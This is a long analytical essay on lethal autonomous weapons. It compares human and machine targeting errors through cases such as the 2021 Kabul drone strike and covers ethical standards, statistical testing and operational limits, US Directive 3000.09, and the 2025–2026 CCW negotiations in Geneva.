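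Warner and colleagues also found that soldiers' conduct can improve. A US commander in Iraq ordered ethics training in which leaders spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from films such as *Platoon* with their own troops. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers sampled from one brigade admitted damaging property unnecessarily. Three months after it, 5.0% of a new sample of 421 did. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct.

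### How soldiers come to shoot the wrong person

In 2012, the psychologist Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues tested in a laboratory how threat affects police officers' decisions to shoot. Thirty-six officers responded to video suspects who suddenly either fired a gun or surrendered. In one version, a device could shoot small plastic bullets back at the officers. Under this threat, the officers fired sooner, aimed less accurately and shot more of the suspects who were surrendering.

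Adam Biggs and colleagues tested volunteers in a simulated shooting game in 2015. Those who were worse at stopping an action they had begun hit more civilians, and practice at stopping reduced the number of civilians hit. Neither experiment put soldiers in real danger, but both suggest that the speed of the decision is part of the problem.

The best field evidence comes from Larry Lewis, who has spent years analysing American operations. In a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA, Lewis found that about half of all the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan were caused by misidentification, meaning that troops aimed at civilians they believed to be the enemy. This figure can't be used as an error rate, because it doesn't show how many attacks hit the right people.

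In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week, and one of the figures seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The soldiers opened fire, killing one girl and wounding four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been using metal sickles to cut grass for their animals. They had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers mistook them for men.

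Soldiers also misidentify their own side. Friendly fire accounted for 19 of the 109 American casualties (17%) in the major fighting in Iraq in 2003. In one attack, pilots killed at least ten Marines near a bridge after hearing that no friendly troops were north of it.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

The crew of an armed drone is much safer than soldiers at an observation post and often has longer to watch, but Lewis found that drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. Drones had good cameras and small weapons, but their chain of command was complicated and information did not reach everyone who needed it.

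On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul were expecting another bombing. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. For about eight hours, drone crews followed a white Toyota driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. They thought he was preparing an attack, and fired a Hellfire missile when he reached home. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children, and the youngest, Hayat, was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

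Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that the US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs). He found no breach of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the failure an "aggregate process breakdown".

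Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study data that the strike team had to judge within hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

Software that searched the video for children might have found this child, and two minutes would have been enough to call off the launch. But it would not have corrected the earlier mistake about who Ahmadi was. An autonomous weapon given that car as its target would have found and struck it. The software would have been most useful as a check on human decisions, which doesn't require a weapon that selects its own targets.

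Said called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions about other drone operations. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions whether the fault lay in the underlying method, and The Intercept (2021) describes the evidence behind such strikes as often "razor thin". If these criticisms are right, an autonomous weapon that relied on the same kind of intelligence would repeat the mistake.

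### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, used the 2006 survey as evidence that there is plenty of room for improvement. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he gives several reasons why machines might eventually behave better than soldiers.

The most convincing argument is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A robot watching the ridge in Kunar could have waited until somebody aimed a weapon, because only the robot would have been at risk. The advantage would have been smaller if the robot had been guarding the soldiers at that post.

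A robot also feels no fear or frustration, and no anger when a comrade dies. It can carry sensors that people lack and quickly combine information from many sources. Arkin thinks designers can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress ignore evidence that contradicts their expectations. He cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew believed they were under attack when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. A robot working beside soldiers could also record their misconduct and report it, which many troops in the survey said they would not do.

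In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin says machines could outperform people in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the machines meet international standards. His argument is a forecast, and most of the evidence for it concerns human failings. We cannot infer from soldiers' many mistakes how many a machine would make. Training data can also bias a machine as fixed expectations bias a soldier, for example if the data included many men with rifles and few girls with sickles.

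### Mercy, context and errors made earlier

Soldiers' emotions also lead them to spare people. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't fire, because a man in that state seemed too much like a fellow creature. The soldier was a lawful target, so a machine could have shot him without breaking the law.

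A count of unlawful killings leaves out this kind of mercy. Arkin even lists soldiers' reluctance to fire among the problems armies face, citing S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15% of American infantry in the Second World War shot at the enemy. Historians doubt Marshall's figures, but some reluctance is real, and it saves enemy lives. Whether removing emotion would do more good than harm depends on how often emotion leads soldiers to spare people and how often it leads them to abuse people, and nobody has counted the people spared.

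Soldiers can also recognise something that nobody told them to look for. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, American helicopter crews fired on three vehicles that they believed were carrying fighters. The pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes running away, realised that they might be women, and stopped firing. The attack had already caused 23 civilian casualties. Developers could train software to recognise such clothing, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

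The Uruzgan strike also supports Arkin. Analysts watching the drone's video had told its crew they saw children, but the report never reached the troops on the ground who made the decision. A well-designed network could have sent it to everyone at once.

Other people can still make mistakes when a machine replaces the person who fires. Designers can make a target profile too broad, workers can label training images wrongly, and commanders can send a weapon somewhere unsuitable. CNA attributes Patriot's shootdown of an American jet in 2003 partly to planners who had set no safe corridors for returning aircraft, and partly to training that did not emphasise checking other sources. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on decades of work on how people and machines share tasks in such systems.

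CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* says there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon, because wider policies and procedures shape every decision to use force. On this view, it makes more sense to compare two ways of organising an attack than to compare a robot with a soldier. Lewis gives the example of the international force in Afghanistan, which changed how it planned operations after an incident in Bala Balouk in 2009 killed at least 26 civilians. Its staff studied normal daily life in an area and placed snipers in advance so that troops would rely less on bombs. Over time, the force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own troops.

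### The reasonable commander, the average soldier and the best one

The law judges attackers by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. This is fair to people, who shouldn't go to prison for honest mistakes, but it is a poor measure of a machine. Said found no breach of the law in the Kabul strike, although it killed ten civilians. A weapon that made such mistakes every week would be unacceptable even if each one was understandable. The person who activates a weapon should still have to meet the legal standard, and a reasonable commander needs to know the weapon's error rate.

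Another possible standard, proposed in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), is that an autonomous weapon should match "the average performance of human-in-the-loop systems", such as piloted drones, in following the laws of war. The post argues that states would then be obliged to use these weapons, because doing so spares their own troops moral, psychological and physical danger.

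It is hard to choose which human average a machine should match. If piloted drones have ten times the incident rate of crewed aircraft, as Lewis found for one period in Afghanistan, a machine could match the drones and still be far worse than the aircraft. The comparison also depends on the job. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, considers autonomous weapons for attacking critical targets, protection and denying terrain to an enemy. An army that wants to deny terrain might otherwise lay mines, which cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. A machine could easily be better than a minefield at making that distinction and still be much worse than a human sentry.

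A stricter standard would require the machine to match the best soldiers. Suppose that ordinary units attack the wrong target in 5% of engagements, the best unit in 1%, and a machine in 3%. Over 100 engagements, using the machine instead of the best unit would cause two more wrongful attacks, but using it instead of an ordinary unit would prevent two. If the army refused to use the machine until it matched the best unit, ordinary units would go on making those two mistakes. The army could also try to train ordinary soldiers better, which might be cheaper.

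### Judging by the risk to civilians

The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, propose a standard based on the risk to civilians. They write *r1* for civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human force, and *r2* for the same civilians' risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. An army may use the weapons only if

*r2* < *r1*,

and only if *r2* is as low as technology allows. Lower risk to the army's own soldiers does not excuse a higher risk to civilians.

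Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. No bridge can withstand every possible flood, so regulators decide how reliable it must be. If the engineers meet that standard and users respect the weight limit, but an extraordinary flood still destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. By the same reasoning, it might be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If regulators, manufacturers and commanders had all done their duty, nobody would be to blame for that non-combatant's death, though the victim's rights would still have been infringed.

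One objection is that this is unfair to civilians on the other side. They never agreed to the weapons, and they carry the remaining risk while the attacker's soldiers stay safe. Simpson and Müller reply that without the weapons these civilians would face a human army, which endangers them more. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

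Simpson and Müller accept that fewer total deaths is not enough by itself. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, five times the original risk. Many people would reject the second policy because it endangers some for the sake of others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can avoid this problem because the weapons would lower the risk to civilians and remove it for the attacker's soldiers.

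However, an average across all civilians could hide this problem. Suppose a human force gives each of 10,000 villagers a 10 in 10,000 risk of wrongful death, so ten deaths are expected. Autonomous weapons cut the risk to 2 in 10,000 for 9,500 of them, but often mistake long farm tools for rifles, which raises it to 60 in 10,000 for the 500 farmers. Expected deaths fall to about five, but each farmer is six times as likely to die. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, using the weapons would be unfair to the farmers. Testers would therefore need separate error rates for groups such as farmers, children and people with disabilities.

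The baseline is also a problem, because a careless army has a high *r1*, which would make it easier for its weapons to pass. Simpson and Müller's second condition helps, since it requires the lowest feasible risk however badly the soldiers behave. But "feasible" should include better training and planning for people as well as better robots, as the changes in Afghanistan show.

Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, objects to judging autonomous weapons by their results. He concedes that they could meet the duty of distinction in some limited roles, but draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to argue that the duty rests on more than the number of people saved. Simpson and Müller also reject simply counting lives, so they and Sparrow disagree about what else an attacker owes the people at risk. Anyone who accepts the risk standard may also have to accept a duty to use the weapons. CNA suggests that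 if the weapons endanger civilians less than soldiers do, the legal requirement to take feasible precautions might oblige an army to use them instead.

### Why a lower error rate may not be enough

An error rate gives the share of attacks that go wrong. Civilians' overall risk also depends on how many attacks there are:

wrongful strikes = number of engagements × error rate.

Suppose soldiers carry out 100 engagements in a month and attack the wrong target in 5 of them. The army then buys cheap autonomous drones with an error rate of 1%. Because the drones put none of its soldiers at risk, it carries out 1,000 engagements the next month and attacks the wrong target in 10. Each attack is one-fifth as likely to go wrong, but the number of wrongful strikes has doubled. The drones would cause fewer wrongful strikes than the soldiers did only if the army used them in fewer than 500 engagements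 a month.

The extra engagements might still be worthwhile. Some of the drones may have replaced artillery fire that would have killed more people, or the attacks may have ended the fighting a month earlier. Finding out would require comparing the whole campaign with what would have happened otherwise. *r1* and *r2* are meant to reflect this difference by measuring the risk from a force's operations, but a manufacturer's test can show only the 1%.

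Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, accepts that autonomous weapons may make it easier for a government to start a war, or to keep a small one going, because it expects to lose fewer soldiers. He replies that this is true of any weapon that works at a distance, and that the effect should fade once the other side has the weapon too. But he also says that if autonomous weapons became cheap and easy to obtain, the consequences "would certainly be bad". Russia's reported use of the cheap Molniya drone suggests that this is already happening, which weakens Müller's case.

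### When every copy makes the same mistake

Two forces with the same average error rate can differ greatly in how many people they wrongly shoot on their worst day. Suppose 100 sentries each have a 1% chance of wrongly shooting someone on a given day. If their errors are independent, the force can expect one wrongful shooting a day, and more than five in a day only about once every five years. Suppose instead that the sentries are 100 robots running the same program, and that they make no mistakes on 99 days out of 100. On the other day, something unusual, such as a local festival where men carry ceremonial swords, causes all 100 to fire. The average is still one wrongful shooting a day, but 100 people die before anyone can react.

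Real forces fall between these extremes. Soldiers share training, orders and rumours, so they often make similar mistakes, and robots in different places see different things, so their mistakes can differ. But a human sentry who sees another shoot a man carrying a sword can shout that it's a festival, whereas a second copy of a robot's program would make the same mistake as the first. An enemy who discovers the flaw can also use it against the whole fleet.

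Shared software has an advantage as well. If engineers find the fault, they can correct it in every robot at once, while an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. Simpson and Müller compare some technologies to medicines. One patient's bad reaction does not show whether a drug is safe enough, so regulators license it based on results from many patients. A similar licence for weapons would require someone to collect reports of wrongful strikes from the whole fleet and to suspend every copy when a pattern appeared. The licence should depend on how the weapons perform on the worst likely day as well as on an average one.

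### Refusing an unlawful order

Every figure so far assumes that the people giving the orders want to avoid wrongful deaths. Salisbury writes that Payne's first rule reflects the accuracy and humanity we expect of human fighters. We also expect them to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and they can't use obedience as an excuse if they carry it out. Payne's wording, taken literally, doesn't require a machine to refuse such an order.

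In October 1956, Israeli border police received orders to shoot villagers who broke a new curfew. Many labourers were still in the fields and could not have heard about it. Commanders in several villages let them come home, but in Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly 50 people. An Israeli court convicted eight of the men involved and said that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying above it.

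An army could turn that order into a target profile of any person outdoors in the area after five o'clock. An autonomous weapon could apply this profile without any false positives, since everyone it shot would fit the description. Copies of the weapon in the other villages would have done the same, while the human commanders there did not. The people who write the profile, load it and launch the weapon could still refuse, but there would be fewer of them and they would not have to look at the labourers.

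Kafr Qasim also shows that soldiers are far from reliable in refusing unlawful orders. Müller argues that robots would reduce war crimes because they follow orders more closely and do not commit crimes on their own initiative, "unless programmed to do so". But he lists their readiness to carry out unlawful orders among the ways they could make war worse. Obedient machines would therefore help most in an army whose commanders obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes don't, and would make things worse where commanders order crimes.

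Designers could build a machine to refuse, as Arkin did in simulation with the ethical governor. In a 2008 report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Abney and Bekey imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot detects many children inside and refuses. It may have more information than the commander, but it may also be wrong, and friendly troops could die because of the delay. Lin and his colleagues also ask who would be responsible for what followed.

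A refusal that only stops the machine from firing is the safest kind, since a false alarm prevents only one attack. If the machine refused because it detected children, for example, it could send the commander that reason with the picture and ask for confirmation. If the commander could then override the refusal without anyone else's approval, the check would catch honest mistakes but not crimes. An army could require a second officer outside the chain of command to approve the override, though that officer might be out of reach when soldiers were under fire. Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders at all.

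Somebody would also have to decide which orders the machine refuses. If the government writes the rules, it can remove them before ordering a massacre. If a private manufacturer keeps control, it could disable a country's weapons in the middle of a war, and so could an enemy who broke into its systems. Parliament could set the rules by law and have independent inspectors check the software, but that works only in a country where the government obeys parliament.

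Human refusal is harder to remove than a software check because it is spread across thousands of people. A ruler who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that some will refuse and others will follow them. With autonomous weapons, the ruler might need only a few loyal technicians and a program without the check.

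## How can a weapon be tested before use and confined once launched?

An army has to find out before launch whether the checks meant to stop a weapon from firing work. After launch, the user can rely only on limits set in advance and on any control that enemy jamming hasn't cut off.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the treaty but carries out these checks, known as weapons reviews, under its own policy. States don't have to disclose their reviews, so outsiders seldom learn what a reviewer tested.

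The reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers, whether the weapon is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it can be directed at a specific military objective. A lawyer can settle these questions for a rifle and leave the rest to the soldier, but in an autonomous weapon software does part of the soldier's job. The answer therefore also depends on how often the software goes wrong and where. The same weapon might pass for use against warships on the open sea but fail for use in a harbour full of ferries. The most useful result is therefore an approval limited to the targets and surroundings for which the evidence is good enough.

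It can be hard to decide what counts as part of a weapon. In September 2026, a UN expert group described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari compares a launcher, which a missile needs, with a weather station that only sends it useful data. In a modern network, the sensor that finds the target may change from day to day. Sari thinks the new wording could make states review equipment that isn't a weapon, and doubts that they intended this. But a review that covered only a drone would miss a fault in the distant sensor that directs its search.

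### What a flawless test proves

Suppose a weapon wrongly strikes in a share *p* of its encounters with things it should leave alone. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a mistake is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A bad weapon can pass a short test by luck. Testers therefore calculate how high the failure rate *p* could be before the chance of a flawless result fell below 5%, the conventional threshold. In *n* independent trials, that chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

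| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Ukraine reportedly held a trial of ten drones near Bakhmut. Even if all ten flew without fault, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. A single failure also increases the number of trials needed. Testers who see one need about 4,700 trials in all to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. If the engineers correct the fault instead, they have a new version of the software and must restart the count from zero.

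The bound holds only if the weapon meets a similar mix of conditions in use as in the test. Suppose 300 of 3,000 flawless trials took place at night, and 30 involved a soldier who was surrendering. The upper bound is 0.1% overall, but 1% at night and about 10% for surrenders. An army that read only the overall figure could send the weapon on a night raid against troops about to surrender, with very little evidence about how it would behave.

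The trials must also be separate events. Three thousand frames of the same lorry on the same road are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A low error rate per encounter can also add up over a mission. If a drone passes 50 civilian vehicles on each mission and wrongly strikes 1 in 1,000, about 5% of missions will include a wrongful strike.

Live trials use up weapons, so 3,000 firings would cost $3 million with $1,000 drones and $3 billion with $1 million missiles. Testers can save money by carrying the software on a piloted aircraft and recording what it would have struck, or by running it in a simulator. The aircraft test leaves out the final dive, which is when the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three people. The value of a simulator test depends on how closely the simulator resembles a battlefield, and detectors that did well on standard images have failed on pictures from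 a real search.

It takes far less testing to show that a weapon is bad than to show that it is good. Five wrongful strikes in 50 trials are enough to reject a manufacturer's claim that only 1 strike in 100 is wrongful, because a weapon with that error rate would make five or more in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tests.

### When the weapon or the enemy changes

Retraining a recognition model changes its responses to all images, including responses the engineers were not trying to improve. Strictly, trials of the old version are therefore not evidence about the new one. Engineers can replay stored recordings to check that the model has not lost an ability, which may take only a night. But if they also used those recordings to guide the retraining, the model may do well on them and still fail on others. A separate set that only the testers can see avoids this problem for the first few uses.

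A weapon that kept learning in service would no longer behave as it did when it passed the test, and copies that had flown over different places would come to behave differently from one another. An army can freeze the software before each mission, though the weapon will then adapt more slowly to new camouflage.

Test results are harder to rely on against an enemy, who will search for conditions in which the weapon fails, including rare ones that the testers' sample of wartime conditions may have missed. For example, software might mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher only when the lorry is carrying long pipes. If 1 in 10,000 lorries carries them, a test with 3,000 lorries picked at random has about a 74% chance of including none. An enemy that discovered the flaw could arrange for hundreds of lorries to carry pipes, leading the attacker to waste munitions on civilian drivers. The failure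 rate would rise sharply without any change to the software.

An army can employ a red team to attack the weapon as an enemy would and try to make it fail. Each success exposes a fault that engineers can fix. If the team finds no faults, the army can't calculate an upper bound on the weapon's failure rate from that result, because the team did not choose its attacks at random and the enemy may be more inventive.

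Engineers can also generalise less from each test when they can't explain the system's output. A gun that ignores everything below a set speed needs only a few tests near that speed, because engineers know the rule and can apply it to all slower objects. A learned model that recognises a bus at 100 metres and at 200 metres may still fail at 150. If engineers can't find the cause of a failure, they also can't tell how many other situations would produce it.

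### Limits that a user can set

Users can offset some of this uncertainty by giving the weapon fewer opportunities to go wrong. Armed forces already do this with most of their autonomous weapons, and the ICRC notes that many of these stay in one place. Users can set seven limits, which jamming affects in very different ways.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs, and what jamming does |
|---|---|---|
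| Target type | Strikes on things unlike the chosen category | Other lawful targets escape. It works without a link, but the user can't correct a poor choice after launch. |
| Area | Strikes in a neighbouring town | Targets outside the boundary escape. Jammed satellite navigation can leave the weapon unsure where the boundary is. |
| Duration | Strikes based on an outdated assessment | The user has to launch again. An onboard clock works without a link. |
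| Number of strikes | A long series of errors | Later targets escape. Jamming can stop several weapons from sharing a count. |
| Keeping civilians out | Harm to people who are not there | Somebody must control the ground or give up surprise with a warning. A jammed weapon may be unable to report that people have returned. |
| Live supervision | Errors that a watcher notices in time | It takes trained people and a radio signal that the enemy may detect. Jamming ends it. |
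| Remote shutdown | Attacks after a surrender or ceasefire | The stop signal needs a link, so it fails when jamming is heaviest. |

Limits on area and duration are especially effective together because their effects multiply. Suppose one civilian lorry that resembles the target enters each square kilometre every two hours. A weapon that watches ten square kilometres for a day will encounter about 120 of them. A weapon that watches one square kilometre for half an hour will encounter an average of one every four missions. If each weapon wrongly strikes 1% of the lorries it encounters, the first will average about 1.2 wrongful strikes per mission and the second about one every 400 missions.

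Limits can therefore replace a great deal of testing. About 300 flawless trials support the 1% error rate. For the all-day mission to carry the same risk as the short one, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 48,000, and showing that would take about 144,000 flawless trials. However, the short mission may find no target. An army that knows roughly where the enemy is can accept that, but one that wants to search a whole district can't replace testing this way.

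Boundaries also need a margin for navigation error. If a jammed drone has to estimate its position and its error grows by 50 metres a minute, it could be a kilometre off after 20 minutes. Its user would have to draw the boundary at least a kilometre short of the nearest village, or shorten the flight.

A drone that explodes on its target can strike only once, but an army that releases 200 of them has allowed up to 200 strikes. The army can cap the total by launching fewer at a time and checking the results in between, but this gives up the advantage of overwhelming the enemy's defences.

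The hardest choice is what the weapon should do when it loses its link to the operator. If it carries on, the enemy can use jamming to prevent the operator from correcting it. If it stops, the enemy can disable it by jamming, and resistance to jamming is a main reason for buying such weapons. A middle course is to narrow the weapon's list of targets when it loses contact. With a link, it might attack vehicles that an operator is watching, and without one only active air-defence radars. It would be less useful, but could still attack the targets that require the least judgement.

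States have written limits like these into treaties before. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. The ICRC says armed forces used land mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable results for civilians. In response, a 1996 protocol required that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that a backup ensure no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. To show with 95% confidence that its mines meet the 1 in 1,000 limit, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 of them without a failure.

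### When must somebody verify the target?

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that "the objectives to be attacked" are military ones. The ICRC and Sari disagree about when the user of an autonomous weapon must finish this check.

The ICRC holds that users must judge every possible strike before activating the weapon, using information that is current up to that moment. On this view, if nobody can intervene after launch, the user must make all decisions about strikes before it.

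Sari thinks the duty lasts until the strike, because it concerns the particular object the weapon finds. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty's wording supports Sari, and so does its history, since drafts as early as 1958 referred to identifying the objective to be attacked.

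International judges have also looked at individual targets. When they tried Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, they looked for credible intelligence about specific military targets there. They found none, and they did not accept the mere possibility that enemy forces were in the town as a defence. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because they fell in a certain kind of zone.

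Checking a target early is not enough. British military guidance gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective after the unit using it has moved elsewhere.

Sari divides verification into four elements. With the Harpy, a munition that hunts air-defence radars, people complete only the legal classification before launch. The weapon performs at least part of the other three in flight, when it gathers signals, checks how well they match, and confirms that a particular emitter belongs to the category.

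An attacker must know that a target is a military objective before weighing civilian harm against the advantage of destroying it. Sari points out that if verification is unfinished at launch, the proportionality assessment is unfinished too. The weapon's sensors can't supply the information about the wider battle needed to complete that assessment.

The treaty places this duty on people, who may have no contact with the weapon after launch. Sari stresses that the law requires users to do everything feasible, not to achieve a perfect result, so a user who loses contact does not automatically break it. But an army could buy a weapon with no communications link and then argue that checking was not feasible. The duty would mean little unless it also applied to the choice of weapon and mission.

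A drone might recognise a model of army lorry by its outline in an area where civilians drive the same model. The ICRC would forbid the launch unless the user could exclude the civilian lorries. Sari's reading would allow the drone to tell them apart in flight if it could do so reliably, but it would also forbid this launch, because an outline does not show who is in the back. The two would disagree about a drone that could see the passengers and identify troops with very few errors. Sari could count the drone's tested performance as part of the verification, while the ICRC would still want the user to have judged the possible strikes beforehand.

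Sari has the better reading of the words "the objectives to be attacked". The ICRC's rule is easier to enforce for a weapon that nobody can call back, because an investigator can examine what its user knew at a definite time. Under either interpretation, a user who doesn't know the weapon's error rate where it will fly has little basis for launching it.

### The American directive

The best-known national rules are in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It can be enough for a person to judge where, when and against what to use the weapon, without approving each strike.

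The directive requires the weapon to work in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Engineers must retest it after changes to its software, including those made by machine learning. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend, or else break off or ask for further input. Designers must also minimise the probability of unintended engagements, but the directive gives no maximum rate, so testers can't use it to decide whether 300 trials are enough or 30,000 are needed.

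Most new autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or very heavy attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

A weapon that only engages targets selected by an operator is "semi-autonomous" and does not need this review. If it loses contact, it must not start choosing new targets. Otherwise, an army could avoid the review by fielding a remotely controlled drone that became autonomous whenever the enemy jammed it.

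A department can change its own directive without a vote in Congress. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in September. In the defence acts for 2024 and 2025, Congress mainly asked for information, requiring notice of changes to the directive and annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws let legislators find out that the Pentagon has loosened a limit but do not prevent it from loosening one.

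### What the Geneva drafts would require

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a shared draft of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

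Much of the argument was about which weapons to cover. The draft of 5 June 2026 described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. A weapon still fits this description if people define the category of target in advance, but not if the attackers choose the particular target or group of targets.

Sari reports that in May 2025 the group dropped the word "identify" from its description of autonomous weapons because selecting a target already includes identifying it. Supporters of the shorter wording thought it left fewer loopholes. Others said that identification was a separate stage and that omitting it made it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from ordinary ones. By December, the description included the word again, along with the clause on categories set by people. Some delegations still worried that the description would cover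 homing missiles already in service.

States also disagreed about the duties. The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provided for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the removal of an earlier demand that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for it. It also called for an explicit ban on weapons that people could not meaningfully control, because the draft created duties of control but did not say that a weapon was illegal if it made those duties impossible to fulfil.

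The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the talks ran late into the night and that Washington wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the agreed elements include:

- use under a responsible human chain of command
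- suitable limits on the scale of the operation, target types, duration and area
- the ability to stop or disable the weapon, where feasible
- measures against biased data and against people's tendency to trust a machine too readily
- human responsibility, which nobody can transfer to a machine.

The elements cover most of the limits in the table above, but the words "suitable" and "where feasible" let each state decide how strict those limits are. The elements specify no failure rate or maximum flight time. In the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the elements also require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That covers part of what Human Rights Watch had asked for.

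States that accepted the text disagreed about its meaning. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The ICRC thought the experts had mostly restated general principles. It named two proposals they had left unsettled, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a ban on those whose behaviour users can't predict. The second had wide support but is not in the final text.

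### The November 2026 decision

The September report left the next step to the treaty's review conference. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the text, though weaker than the discussions behind it, was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

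The committee can decide by majority, but the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November needed consensus. It couldn't even agree on its agenda or rules of procedure. Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares the main proposals on autonomous weapons with what the conference adopted when it closed overnight on 20–21 November:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
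| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of members | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

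The adopted mandate requires the GGE to write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the law of armed conflict applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. The GGE must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must then recommend a legal form in its report, including whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate". Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the GGE only had to list the elements of an instrument.

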